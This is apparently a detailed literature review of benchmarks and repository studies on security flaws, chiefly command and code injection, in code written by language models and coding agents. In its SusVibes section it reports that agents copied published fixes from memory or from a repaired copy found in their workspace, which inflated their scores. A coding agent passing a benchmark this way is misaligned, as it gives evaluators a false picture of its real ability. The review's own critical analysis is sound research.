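| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 7 | 6 |

Command injection was the most frequent flaw for all three models, but two of the 12 prompts called for it. One was for a console from which the user can run operating-system commands. The other was for a program that runs a command string from the user in the system shell, and it ruled out any sanitising of the input. A program that follows these instructions runs whatever the user types, which gives users no new power if they are at their own computer.

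Two such prompts in three languages make six programs per model, so 8, 7 and 6 findings are about what one would expect if the models followed the prompts. Santos Galeano and colleagues wanted to know whether models would follow insecure requests without objecting. The counts are relevant to that question, but they are not evidence of how often a model introduces command injection by mistake.

The Python share of these findings is unknown, though Santos Galeano and colleagues mention `subprocess.run` with `shell=True` as a typical Python flaw. They scanned the Python code with Bandit and filtered its warnings by confidence, not severity. Bandit's low-severity warning for importing `subprocess` could therefore have counted as command injection.

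None of these studies reports results for code injection through `eval` or `exec` (CWE-94). Neither Copilot study had a task for it, Morkonda and colleagues did not look for it, and Santos Galeano and colleagues give no figure for it. Most of these results would therefore be the same even if a model had used `eval` on untrusted input in every program.

### Veracode's pass rates

The most prominent source for current models is Veracode, an American company that sells code-scanning software. Since July 2025 it has repeated much the same set of 80 tasks, each a function with a comment describing the code to fill in. The prompt does not mention security. The tasks cover four languages (Python, Java, JavaScript and C#) and four flaws, with five tasks for each combination, according to Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026). Veracode's own static scanner then checks the models'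 code.

The four flaws are SQL injection, cross-site scripting, weak cryptography and log injection, in which unfiltered user text written to a log file can forge entries. The test includes neither command injection nor code injection, so a model that always put untrusted input into shell commands could still rank first in Veracode's table.

Of the four flaws, SQL injection is the most similar to command injection. Models now avoid it in about 84% of Veracode's tasks, but the rate for command injection may differ. In the Copilot tests, the two flaws had similar rates in Python. In 2021, 58% of programs were vulnerable on the SQL tasks and 65% on the ping task, and in 2023 the figures were 44% and 45%. But the 2023 results for the three SQL tasks ranged from 0 of 16 programs vulnerable to 19 of 27, so the match may be a coincidence. The Copilot tests also don't show whether the two flaws have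 become rarer at the same pace since then.

The first edition, announced in Veracode's *AI-Generated Code Poses Major Security Risks* (2025), found security flaws in 45% of cases across more than 100 models, a pass rate of 55%. The average pass rate stayed almost the same for a year and was 56% in Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), published in July. On 29 October, Veracode (2026) announced an average of 62%, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol tied for first at 73%.

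*Veracode Finds AI-Generated Code Still Struggles With Security* (Underhill, 2026) gives the July scores by language. For October, *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy* (Vonk, 2026) covers Veracode's post "GenAI Code Security Fall 2026" and its numbers.

| Security pass rate | Spring 2026 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline average | 55% | 56% | 62% |
| Python | 62% | 63% | Between 57% and 64% |
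| Java | 29% | 30% | 31% |
| SQL injection | 82% | 83% | 83.7% |
| Weak cryptography | 86% | 87% | 87.4% |
| Cross-site scripting | 15% | 15% | 18% |
| Log injection | 13% | 12% | 12.6% |
| Mean of the four flaws | 49% | 49% | 50.4% |

Python scores above the headline figure mainly because Java scores so low. In the spring edition Python was the best of the four languages, but C# and JavaScript were within five points of it. Python's score has also changed very little. Veracode described it as comparatively flat in the update after the first report. For October, Vonk gives a range of 57% to 64% for the three languages other than Java, so Python can have gained at most about one point since July, while the headline figure rose by six.

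The last row of the table shows that the headline average doesn't match the averages by flaw and by language. If every model attempts the same 80 tasks, with equal numbers for each language and flaw, all three should be equal. In the spring the flaws averaged 49%, the languages 51.5% and the headline was 55%. Vonk noticed a wider gap in October. The 18 models' scores average 62.1%, but the four flaws average 50.4% and the four languages 52.9%. A different weighting might explain this, but Vonk found no explanation in Veracode's post.

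The July figures have a similar inconsistency. Veracode gives an average of 51% for models that specialise in code and 52% for general-purpose models, so the two groups together cannot average the 56% in the headline. One possible explanation is that the breakdowns cover every model Veracode has tested, while the headline covers only the latest ones. The breakdowns would then be lower and change more slowly, as they do in the table. In that case the Python figures mostly describe older models, and current ones may well do better.

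However, Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) describes the 56% as an average over four rounds of testing and more than 100 models. If that is right, the rise to 62% is the difference between the October result for 18 models and an average that goes back to the start of the programme.

Even the two latest rounds covered different models. Veracode tested 11 new models for the July edition, six of which scored between 50% and 53%, and by October the list had 18 models. As Vonk points out, an average can rise because stronger models join, without any single model improving. The record of 73% is also only one to three points above the 70% to 72% that the spring update reports for OpenAI's GPT-5 models with extended reasoning. In its October announcement, Veracode instead compares the record with a previous high of 68%, which GPT-5.5 scored in July.

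The best models have probably improved on the harder flaws, even if the averages don't show it. Under equal weighting, a model that always avoided SQL injection and weak cryptography would still need to pass 46% of the other tasks to reach 73%. That is far above the 18% and 12.6% that Veracode reports for cross-site scripting and log injection.

Veracode sells scanners, so it benefits commercially when generated code looks unsafe. Vonk notes that the October post recommends a mid-priced model combined with Veracode's scanner over a top model with no checking. This interest makes Veracode's report of an improvement somewhat easier to believe, but it is also a reason for caution about the level of the scores. Veracode's scanner decides which programs pass, so every false alarm counts against a model. Veracode checks that the code is syntactically valid but not that it does what the comment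 asks.

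## Tests that run the generated code

Veracode's test would probably pass a function that did nothing, since it has no flaw to detect. Some benchmarks avoid this problem by running two sets of tests on each program. The functional tests give the program ordinary input and check the result. The security tests try to trigger a known flaw, for example with input that would make an unsafe program run an extra command. The main score is the share of programs that pass both sets.

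Security and functionality tests have to cover the same programs. *CWEval* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) tested a small model, CodeLlama-7B, before and after training with SafeCoder, a method meant to make models write secure code. In earlier tests, which used separate tasks for security and functionality, the trained model was much more secure and no less capable. On tasks that measured both, the share of programs that worked fell from 31% to 15% after training, and the share that worked and were secure fell from 14% to 7%. Peng and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to avoid security-sensitive operations altogether.

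If $F$ is the share of programs that work and $S$ the share that work and are secure, two other measures follow:

$$\text{gap} = F - S \qquad\qquad \text{insecure share of working code} = \frac{F - S}{F}$$

The gap between the share of a model's programs that work ($F$) and the share that both work and are secure ($S$) can grow even when the proportion of working programs that are insecure stays the same. If $F$ rises from 40% to 80% and $S$ rises from 20% to 40%, the gap doubles from 20 to 40 percentage points, but half of the working programs are insecure both times.

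### Single functions

CWEval has 119 tasks in C, C++, Go, JavaScript and Python, covering 31 types of flaw. Eleven tasks on memory errors exist only in C. Peng and colleagues give no figure for Python, but if the other tasks were split evenly among the five languages, about 22 would be in Python. In each task, the model receives a function header and a description that does not mention security, and writes the function body. For each task, Peng and colleagues also wrote at least one working solution that passes the security test and at least one that fails it. These solutions show that the flaw can occur in working code and that a programmer can avoid it.

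The security tests run the program and check its return value, its running time or its effect on stored data, depending on the flaw.

*Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) compared 32 models on the same tasks in October 2026, with 100 programs per task from each model. The first four rows of the table come from the original paper and the last from the new study.

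| Model | Works | Works and is secure | Insecure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81% | 50% | 38% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78% | 47% | 40% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 69% | 38% | 45% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 69% | 36% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 66% | 30% |

Google's gap fell only from 31 points with Gemini 1.5 Pro to 28 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the insecure share of its working code fell by a third. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, had the smallest gap among the newest flagship models, 13 points, down from about 30 for GPT-4o. 81% of GPT-4o's programs worked and a larger share of GPT-5.6 Sol's did, so between 13% and 16% of GPT-5.6 Sol's working code was insecure. Most of OpenAI's improvement came with GPT-5 in 2025, and its gap has not narrowed since.

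The scores may overstate the improvement, because CWEval is older than most of these models and its tasks may have been in their training data. But Santos de Moura and colleagues point out that exposure to the tasks can't explain the flaws that persist in the newest models, such as log injection, which nearly all of them still allow.

CWEval has code injection tasks only in Python and JavaScript, where the function must evaluate an expression from an outside source. In Python, models usually parsed the expression into a syntax tree, which is safe if the code then allows only arithmetic. JavaScript's standard library has no such parser, and models mostly called `eval` or an equivalent. The flaw had almost disappeared from Gemini 2.5 Pro's code but returned in Gemini 3.1 Pro's, though the rates combine the two languages. Santos de Moura and colleagues do not discuss a result for command injection.

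Results for a single flaw often come from only one or two tasks, so the wording of a prompt can determine the result. For unsafe deserialisation in Python, 80% of working programs were insecure, mostly because the prompt already imported PyYAML's unsafe loader and the models used it. The rate was zero in JavaScript, where the YAML loader is safe by default.

### Whole web applications

*BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025), which Lunghi and colleagues used to check scanners, tests larger programs. It combines specifications for 28 web applications, such as a calculator and an image converter, with each of 14 web frameworks in six languages, making 392 tasks. Four of the frameworks are for Python, so 112 tasks (29%) are in Python. *BaxBench* lists command injection as a possible flaw in five of the applications and code injection in three, which gives 20 and 12 Python tasks respectively.

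The exploits for these flaws send requests to the running application, as any outside user could. To test the calculator for code injection, they submit expressions that would run a harmless command, then check for the command's output in the reply or for a file the command would have created.

Vero and colleagues tested 11 models from 2024 and early 2025 on BaxBench. OpenAI's o1 had the highest share of working applications (60%), but o3-mini had the highest share that both worked and resisted every exploit (35%). For each model, exploits succeeded against about half of the working applications. BaxBench tests each application for 3.3 types of flaw on average and counts it as insecure if any exploit succeeds, which makes it stricter than CWEval, which tests each program for one flaw.

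Vero and colleagues also report each flaw separately, as a share of the working applications in which it could occur. These are the rates with no security reminder in the prompt:

| Framework | Command injection | Code injection | Cross-site scripting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python, aiohttp | 1% | 14% | 78% |
| Python, Django | 1% | 48% | 96% |
| Python, FastAPI | 1% | 42% | 64% |
| Python, Flask | 5% | 9% | 99% |
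| JavaScript, four frameworks | 15% to 19% | 32% to 52% | 90% to 95% |

Command injection was rare in Python, so it contributed little to BaxBench's headline rate. Code injection was much more common, mainly because of the calculator task, where 46% of working programs across all languages had the flaw. The shortest way to write a calculator is to pass the user's expression to `eval`. Secure calculators were about 15% longer than insecure ones, compared with 6% across the benchmark.

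The Python rates for command injection are far below the 65% and 45% from the two Copilot ping tests, partly because of the choice of tasks. In three of the five applications, almost no program in any language had the flaw. Two of those three process PDF files, and a program can save an uploaded file under a name it generates, so text from the user need not reach the command. The highest rate, 37% across all languages, was for an application that monitors running processes. If every Python case came from that application, and all five applications had equal numbers of working programs, its rate in Python would be between 5% and 25%. A program can also do some of these jobs without running a command, in which case it counts as safe.

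JavaScript's higher rate may come from Node.js's `exec`, which always uses a shell.

Lunghi and colleagues more recently found flaws in 41% of DeepSeek-V4.1-flash's working applications. That rate covers all types of flaw together, and their mix of tasks may have been different.

### New features in existing projects

*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces SusVibes, a benchmark entirely in Python for testing coding agents, which are language models connected to software that lets them read a project's files, edit them and run commands. "Vibe coding" means describing what a program should do and accepting the agent's code with little review. The current version of SusVibes has 186 tasks from 100 open-source projects, which average 236,000 lines of code.

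Each task starts from a real security fix. Zhao and colleagues took the project from just before the fix and had an agent delete the code for the affected feature. Another agent wrote a request for the missing feature without mentioning security. The agent being tested then has to rebuild the feature. The functional tests come from the project before the fix, and the security tests are based on the ones its developers added with the fix. Zhao and colleagues kept a task only if the old code passed the functional tests but failed the security tests, and the fixed code passed both.

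SWE-agent, a research agent, got the most features working when it used Claude 4 Sonnet. In that setup, 57.0% of the features worked, but only 11.8% were both working and secure. The highest share that were both working and secure was 12.9%, for SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro. The agents scored this low even though their prompt included a general reminder to follow good security practice.

Some of the flaws are much subtler than an unsafe shell call. In one task, the agent had to rewrite the function that checks passwords in the web framework Django. The agent's version returned immediately if an account had no usable password, whereas the secure version runs a dummy check that takes about as long as a real one. An outsider could use the difference in response time to work out which usernames exist.

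SusVibes includes command injection, argument injection and code injection, and checks for them with the projects' own security tests. Zhao and colleagues report results only for broad groups of flaws, and they group these three with SQL injection and cross-site scripting. The tasks have about 200 flaw labels of 79 types, an average of about 2.5 per type, so a separate rate for command injection would probably be based on very few tasks.

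Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* reports newer scores on an earlier version of SusVibes with 200 tasks. Endor Labs sells security software for coding agents. In the best result, from April 2026, the coding tool Cursor with GPT-5.5 got 84.9% of features working and 24.0% both working and secure. Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6 also got 84.9% working, but only 11.2% both working and secure. The latest run dates from 30 May 2026, so models released since then are not included.

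Zhao and colleagues asked five software engineers to review the security tests for the original 200 tasks in SusVibes. The engineers judged that 6.5% of the tests checked details of the developers' own fix, and that another 44% checked the right property but might reject some unusual secure solutions. Both faults make agents look less secure than they are. The engineers rewrote the faulty tests, and the benchmark ended up with 186 tasks.

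The revision made little difference to the score of SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet. According to Endor Labs' *Is AI coding safe?*, this pair originally got 61% of features working and 10.5% both working and secure, compared with 57.0% and 11.8% after the revision. When Endor Labs ran the pair on the old 200-task version, it got 55.3% and 7.8%. The two results on the old version therefore differ by more than the original and revised results do.

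*Recall, not reasoning* (Compagna, 2026) describes two more problems in the Endor Labs runs. Scores depended on how many tests failed, not which ones. In a task from the image library Pillow, one solution failed the only security test but still counted as secure, because it had two failures and the task allowed up to three. Other solutions passed their security tests but counted as insecure.

Agents had also copied existing fixes. Compagna counts 182 confirmed cases. In 137 of them, the model appeared to have remembered the published fix from its training data, sometimes reproducing long comments word for word. In six cases, the agent found a repaired copy of the code in its workspace. After Endor Labs corrected for both problems, the joint score of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 23.5% to 14.5%, while GPT-5.4's score rose by 4.5 points.

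Excluding remembered fixes makes sense for measuring how well an agent reasons about unfamiliar code. But a remembered fix is still secure, so the uncorrected scores, which were low (24.7% at most), may better describe what a user gets when working on well-known code.

### Proving flaws with a solver

*Broken by Default* (Blain and Noiseux, April 2026) used formal verification, which looks for a mathematical proof of a flaw instead of attacking the running program. Seven models each answered the same 500 prompts for code in C, C++ and Python, and a tool called COBALT found a flaw in 55.8% of the 3,500 programs. COBALT is Blain and Noiseux's own tool, and they founded the company Cobalt AI.

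COBALT first searches the code for suspicious patterns. For some of them it then writes the condition for a fault as a formula and passes this to Z3, a solver that looks for values that make a formula true. The main example is C code that reserves memory for *n* numbers of four bytes each. In 32-bit arithmetic, results start again from zero at $2^{32}$, so a very large *n* can produce a very small reservation:

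$$4 \times (2^{30} + 1) \bmod 2^{32} = 4$$

The program then reserves four bytes, room for a single number, and overruns them when it writes the rest.

Z3 proves that such a value exists, but not that an attacker can supply it, because the formula lets *n* take any 32-bit value. In the real program, other code might limit *n* or set it to a constant. The proof therefore shows an insecure pattern that may not be exploitable. The result also depends on 32-bit arithmetic. Most current computers would do this multiplication in 64 bits, where a positive 32-bit *n* can't make it overflow.

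Only 1,055 findings had a proof of this kind, so proofs cover at most about 30% of the programs. The remainder of the 55.8% is based on pattern matches, much like Bandit's warnings. Blain and Noiseux also built demonstrations for seven selected flaws. Six of them worked, but none involved command injection.

In an early trial with 50 prompts, CodeQL reported none of the 90 flaws that Z3 had proved. Blain and Noiseux see this as a limitation of CodeQL. The result may partly reflect the two tools' different assumptions about input, since a short generated function often contains no source that CodeQL treats as untrusted.

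The study contributes little on command injection in Python. It groups command injection with SQL injection and path traversal in one category, with a combined rate of 56%. The early trial gives separate figures for Python, where COBALT flagged 82 of 163 programs and Z3 provided a proof for 22. Python's ordinary integers don't overflow, so the main C example has no direct equivalent. Blain and Noiseux report no functional tests, so their results can't show whether security has kept up with capability.

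### Whether capability has outrun security

A study published in July 2026 by Ilya Kabanov of The Weather Report found that the security of code written by language models had not kept up with their ability to write working code. Checkmarx, which sells application security software, paid for the study but said that it neither designed the tests nor influenced the conclusions. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Kabanov gave 200 tasks to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and two of Google's Gemini models, 3.5 Flash and 3.1 Pro. The models solved 83% to 95% of the tasks, up from 44% to 61% for an earlier generation, but only 24% to 36% of the answers both worked and avoided the flaw that the task was designed to expose.

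The tasks came from SusVibes and CyberSecEval, a benchmark from Meta based on code snippets. Lagonsin doesn't separate the results by benchmark, but the joint scores probably come from SusVibes, which also had 200 tasks in its first version and a best early result of 61% working. CyberSecEval can't produce a joint score in its standard form. Its detector searches for insecure patterns, and Peng and colleagues note that the benchmark's incomplete snippets make it impractical to test whether the code works. They also found that the detector flagged only 562 of the 1,916 vulnerable samples that come with it.

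If so, Kabanov measured both rates on the same tasks, which is better evidence than comparing Veracode's pass rates with some other test of coding ability. It also means that security improved. Kabanov's scores are two to three and a half times the 10.5% joint score of the agent that got 61% of features working in the first SusVibes tests, although differences between the agents could account for some of this. Endor Labs tested the same four models and found lower joint scores, from 14.5% to 24.0%, perhaps because it excluded copied fixes.

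The Endor Labs results make it possible to compare successive models in the same coding tool:

| Coding tool and model | Works | Works and is secure | Insecure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor, GPT-5.3 | 48.0% | 14.5% | 70% |
| Cursor, GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 24.0% | 72% |
| Cursor, Gemini 3 Pro | 27.9% | 5.6% | 80% |
| Cursor, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.2% | 15.1% | 79% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.5 | 68.7% | 8.4% | 88% |
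| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 73.7% | 14.5% | 80% |

The gap widened from 34 to 61 points for OpenAI and from 22 to 58 for Google. It grew because the newer models got many more features working, and most working features were insecure, in about the same proportion as before. Claude's gap hardly changed, and its working code became somewhat more secure. On SusVibes, then, the share of features that work has risen by more percentage points than the share that are also secure, but both have risen. On CWEval, where the tasks are much smaller, every model family that Santos de Moura and colleagues followed now writes more secure working code than it did at the start, and OpenAI's gap has more than halved.

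All three benchmarks use tasks that are easy to get wrong. Peng and colleagues built theirs around known types of flaw, and Vero and colleagues chose applications with potential vulnerabilities and refined their exploits partly on code written by GPT-4o. SusVibes is the most selective, because it includes only features that a human developer had already written insecurely. By design, those developers' first versions would score 100% for working code and 0% for working and secure code. An agent's score of 24% on the second measure therefore can't be used to estimate how often it would write ordinary features that work and are secure. Choosing tasks this way affects the level of the scores more than the trend, since old and new models are tested on the same tasks.

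Kabanov's results also suggest that models have security knowledge that they don't always use in their code. In several cases, a model named the right defence in its planning notes but left it out of the code. A simple security reminder raised the joint score by only 1 to 8 points on the tasks set in existing projects. When Kabanov had the models analyse threats before writing, the joint score rose to 43–49%, and a security review afterwards brought it to 47–56%. The extra steps took four to five times as much computing as writing the code alone.

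Of the three benchmarks, only BaxBench reports separate command injection rates for each model, and these rates cover none of the 2026 releases. Across all languages, code injection was much rarer in the stronger models. It occurred in 81% of the relevant working applications from Qwen2.5 7B, 17% of those from GPT-4o, 5% of those from o1 and none of those from o3-mini. Command injection rates did not improve in the same way. They were 8% for GPT-4o and 7% for both o1 and o3-mini. Qwen2.5 7B, the smallest model, had a rate of only 2%, possibly because the few applications it got working were the simplest.

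## AI-written code in public repositories and vulnerability records

Benchmarks use tasks that are easy to get wrong, so they can't show how often flaws occur in the code that people keep. To find out, several groups have searched GitHub, the largest host of open-source projects, for AI-written code and scanned it for flaws. Another group starts from published vulnerabilities and traces them back to check whether an AI tool wrote the faulty lines.

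Researchers who study AI-written code in public repositories and vulnerability records need to identify which code came from an AI. Git, which keeps a project's history on GitHub, records who saved each change but not who or what wrote it. Researchers therefore rely on labels, such as a programmer's comment crediting ChatGPT or a commit that lists a coding tool as co-author. Their studies leave out AI-written code that has no label.

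### Files that credit an AI tool

For *Security Weaknesses of Copilot-Generated Code in GitHub Projects*, Fu, Liang and colleagues (2025) searched GitHub for phrases such as "by GitHub Copilot". They kept files in which a comment credited Copilot, Amazon CodeWhisperer or Codeium. They also kept the Python and JavaScript files of projects whose description said that one of these tools had written everything, but left out solutions to programming exercises. This gave 733 files, 672 of them from Copilot. Most date from 2022 and 2023 and come from small projects with few users.

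Fu and colleagues scanned the Python files with CodeQL and Bandit, removed false alarms by hand, and counted a file as affected if a finding from either tool remained. By this measure, 124 of the 419 Python files (just under 30%) had a weakness, as did 76 of the 314 JavaScript files (24%). The 200 affected files had 628 weaknesses between them. These were the most frequent types:

| Weakness | Findings, Python and JavaScript together |
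|---|---|
| Weak randomness (CWE-330) | 114 |
| Code injection (CWE-94) | 62 |
| Cross-site scripting (CWE-79) | 60 |
| Command injection (CWE-78) | 39 |
| Program run without its full path (CWE-427) | 35 |
| Variable used before it has a value (CWE-457) | 30 |

These counts combine the two languages, but Fu and colleagues also rank the top five types in each. Command injection ranks second in Python but is not in the top five for JavaScript. The fifth JavaScript type has at most 11 findings, so at least 28 of the 39 command injection findings must be in Python. Even if each one were in a different file, no more than 9% of the Python files would have one. Code injection ranks first in JavaScript but is not in Python's top five, so Python had at most 29 of the 62 code injection findings.

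Many of the other findings would never help an attacker. Bandit warns about ordinary uses of Python's `random` module, and 16% of the Python files were for games. A card game that shuffles its deck with `random` can get the same CWE number as a website that uses it to make session tokens.

The command injection count may also include safe calls. Bandit classifies a missing program path as CWE-78, and Fu and colleagues sensibly moved those warnings to CWE-427. It is unclear what they did with Bandit's warning about `subprocess` calls that use no shell. A safe call such as `["ls", dirname]` triggers both warnings, and the two totals, 39 and 35, are nearly equal. This would be consistent with most of the calls being harmless, although the manual check may have removed such calls.

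Fu and colleagues also tested whether Copilot Chat, an assistant based on GPT-4, could repair the code. They randomly chose 90 affected files containing 295 weaknesses and tried three prompts. One was the built-in `/fix` command, one asked whether the code had a security weakness and told Copilot Chat to fix it, and one included the scanners' warnings. They then scanned the new code with the same tools.

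| Weakness | Before | Repaired with `/fix` | Repaired with a general question | Repaired with the warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 295 | 57 (19%) | 94 (32%) | 163 (55%) |
| Weak randomness | 55 | 5 | 13 | 54 |
| Code injection | 42 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| Command injection | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the warnings to the prompt raised Copilot Chat's repair rate from 32% to 55%, but more than half of that gain came from fixes for weak randomness, where the usual repair is to replace one module with another. The warnings did not improve the repair rate for code injection, and Copilot Chat resolved none of the command injection findings with any prompt.

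Fu and colleagues suggest that these repairs need more understanding of the surrounding program. That may be true of some, but replacing a shell string with an argument list is often mechanical. The scanner could be part of the explanation, because Bandit still gives a correctly repaired call a CWE-78 warning, and the repair would look like a failure unless someone removed that warning by hand. The test also used an assistant that is now several generations old.

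For *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, Schreiber and Tippe (2025) ran a similar but larger search in February 2024. They collected 7,703 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript files, over 90% of them from ChatGPT, and scanned them with CodeQL alone. CodeQL reported a problem with a CWE number in 606 of ChatGPT's Python files (16.2%) and 32 of Copilot's (18.5%).

These are not rates of exploitable flaws, or even of security flaws. Schreiber and Tippe used a set of CodeQL queries that covers code quality as well as security, and MITRE's list has numbers for many ordinary programming faults. An assignment to a variable that the program never uses is CWE-563. In Copilot's Python files, this accounted for 136 of the 238 findings:

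| Finding in Copilot's Python files | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment to a variable that is never used (CWE-563) | 136 | 57% |
| Error caught and then ignored (CWE-390) | 27 | 11% |
| Exception handler that catches almost everything (CWE-396) | 24 | 10% |
| All others | 51 | 21% |

Dead code and calls with the wrong number of arguments complete Copilot's top five. ChatGPT's list is similar, with unused assignments first, followed by broad exception handlers, dead code, files and other resources that the program never closes, and ignored errors. These faults make a program harder to maintain or more likely to fail, but they rarely help an attacker.

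Command injection is not in the top five for Python with either tool. For ChatGPT, it made up at most 5.75% of the findings, the share of the fourth type on the list. However, Schreiber and Tippe include it among the most critical flaws they found, with an average severity of 8.68 out of 10. They took that score from published CVEs of the same type, so it doesn't show how serious the cases in these files were.

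Their more reassuring figure, that 87.9% of the files had no identifiable vulnerability, also has problems. CodeQL missed about two thirds of the vulnerable programs in Firouzi and Ghafari's test, and it has less context when it analyzes files outside their projects.

Some of the flaws may have come from people rather than the AI tools. Schreiber and Tippe treated all code below the comment crediting an AI tool as AI-written. The first security-related finding came a median of 43 lines after that comment and an average of 121, far enough that a person could have written the flawed code.

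Schreiber and Tippe suggest choosing Copilot over ChatGPT for Python when security matters, because they calculate 1,739 lines of code per finding for Copilot and 399 for ChatGPT. However, their totals give one finding per 163 lines for Copilot (238 findings in 38,697 lines) and one per 229 for ChatGPT (2,468 in 565,991), which would favor ChatGPT. Since most of the findings concern quality rather than security, neither calculation is a good reason to prefer either tool for security.

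### Commits signed by coding tools

Newer coding agents sign much of their work automatically, which gives researchers far more labelled code. Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, searched GitHub activity from January 2024 to March 2026 for the accounts, email addresses and co-author lines that coding tools use. In projects with at least 100 stars, a rough measure of popularity, they found 302,579 commits attributed to Copilot, Claude, Cursor, Gemini and Devin across 6,299 repositories. Two of the researchers checked 99 commits by hand and confirmed every attribution.

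For each commit, Liu and colleagues scanned the changed Python, JavaScript and TypeScript files as they were before and after the commit. They counted an issue as introduced if it appeared only in the later version, on a line the commit had changed. This is more direct than scanning a whole file because it separates new problems from existing ones.

Liu and colleagues counted 484,366 introduced issues, of which 89.3% were code smells, such as unused variables. Another 22,687 were security issues, which they identified with Semgrep. These came from 5,142 commits, or 1.7% of the total. This rate is far below the 30% of Python files in Fu and colleagues' study, but the two are not directly comparable because a commit may change only a few lines, whereas a file can contain flaws anywhere in its code. Liu and colleagues also used neither Bandit nor CodeQL.

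Five rules produced most of the security issues:

| Semgrep rule | Issues |
|---|---|
| Path traversal through `path.join` or `path.resolve` | 8,677 |
| Unsafe format string | 4,792 |
| Regular expression that is not a fixed string | 1,212 |
| Child process execution | 607 |
| Raw database query in SQLAlchemy | 591 |

The 607 alerts for child process execution flag possible command injection, but probably not in Python. The module for starting other programs is called `child_process` in Node.js, which runs JavaScript on servers, and `subprocess` in Python. Liu and colleagues do not say which language the alerts are for. If they are for JavaScript, no rule about Python shell calls was in the top five, so each such rule produced at most 591 alerts, or 2.6% of the security issues. Semgrep has several of these rules, and together they could exceed that number.

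Liu and colleagues do print one Python case. In a project called hysteria2, Copilot added this call:

```python
subprocess.run(
    "systemctl stop hysteria-iptables.service 2>/dev/null",
    shell=True
)
```

The command stops a background service, and `2>/dev/null` discards any error messages. The whole string is fixed, so an attacker can't inject anything. Liu and colleagues call this security debt because the code would become dangerous if a programmer later replaced the service name with a value from outside the program.

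A later commit, with the message "Improve code security by removing shell=True from subprocess calls", changed the code to argument lists:

```python
subprocess.run(
    ["systemctl", "disable", "hysteria-iptables.service"],
    stderr=subprocess.DEVNULL
)
```

The last argument discards error messages without needing a shell. This line disables the service instead of stopping it, so it may have replaced a neighbouring call. Liu and colleagues credit the change to a human developer in one place and to a Copilot-assisted commit in another, and both attributions could be right. The change was worthwhile, but the insecure pattern it removed was not an exploitable vulnerability.

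The original call might not appear in the count of 22,687, because Semgrep's standard rule for `shell=True` ignores commands that are literal strings. Either another rule flagged it or Liu and colleagues found the example some other way.

Across the three languages, the AI commits introduced about 1.5 security issues for each one they removed. A growing project normally gains some issues because programmers add more code than they delete, but growth can't explain the whole surplus, since the same commits removed slightly more code smells than they introduced (439,817 removed, 432,748 introduced). Liu and colleagues didn't compare these commits with human ones, partly because unlabeled commits may also contain AI-written code, so the ratio doesn't show that AI tools do worse than people.

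Liu and colleagues also found that 22.7% of the issues were still present in the latest version of the project they were found in. That rate covers issues of every kind. Security issues make up less than 5% of the total, and Liu and colleagues don't report a separate rate for them. The overall rate was similar for issues more than nine months old (22.8%) and those less than three months old (21.3%), which suggests that most of the issues that disappear do so early.

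The method also counts issues as resolved when a developer deletes or rewrites the file containing them, even if nobody repaired them. Liu and colleagues scanned commits on all branches (parallel versions of a project), so a flaw on a branch that nobody merged could count as resolved even though it never reached the main version.

To measure precision, two of the researchers inspected a random sample of 99 issues and judged 85.9% of them real. If the sample matched the overall proportions, only about five of the 99 would be security issues, so the figure mostly measures how well the tools find code smells and may be too optimistic for security. Firouzi and Ghafari, who looked only at security flaws in Python, put Semgrep's precision at 0.52.

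*Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) examines 675 pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project's maintainers can accept or reject. Semgrep found at least one new issue in 104 of these security-related pull requests (15.4%) and 853 issues in all. Inefficient regular expressions were the most common type. Command injection was also frequent, which the study attributes to agents sometimes building shell commands by joining strings. The figures combine several languages and include pull requests that maintainers rejected or had not yet decided on, so some of this code never became part of a project.

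### Published vulnerabilities traced to AI tools

A CVE is stronger evidence than a scanner's alert because it records a specific vulnerability in released software, whereas an alert may be false or harmless. *Vibe Security Radar*, from the Systems Software & Security Lab (SSLab) at Georgia Tech, tracks CVEs and similar public advisories for vulnerable code that an AI tool wrote.

For example, suppose a project publishes an advisory about command injection in `list_directory`, the function from the start of this reference. The Radar looks for the commit that fixed the flaw, in this case by replacing the shell string with an argument list. It then runs `git blame` on the code from before the fix. This command shows which commit last changed each line, which leads to the commit that added the shell call.

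The next step is to look for an AI tool's signature in that commit. Vibe Security Radar's methods page lists 40 tools it can recognise from co-author lines, bot email addresses and other markers. If there is a match, a language model reads the fix to identify the vulnerability, then judges whether the AI-written commit introduced it. The project's software page, *vibe security radar*, gives a precision of about 80% for an initial screening and describes a further investigation by an agent that can search the affected repository's history.

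The language model is used partly because `git blame` shows who last changed a line, not who introduced the mistake. If an agent only reformats an old shell call, `git blame` attributes the line to the agent. It can also miss AI-written code that a person later reformats, because that person's commit may have no AI signature.

Signatures can also mislead. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026), a November study of AI involvement in security fixes, warns that anyone can write anything in Git's author fields and that a tool's name may match a person's. Claude and Devin, for example, are also first names. Missing signatures are probably the bigger problem, because a developer who pastes code from a chatbot leaves no trace for the Radar to find.

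The Radar's latest total is 78 AI-linked vulnerabilities from 1 May 2025 to 24 March 2026, with 43 rated High or Critical. They come from a set of 46,831 advisories, of which about 11,200 (24%) had a fix. The 78 cases are about 0.7% of the advisories with a fix. The true AI-linked share could be much higher, since the Radar misses AI-written code without a tool's signature.

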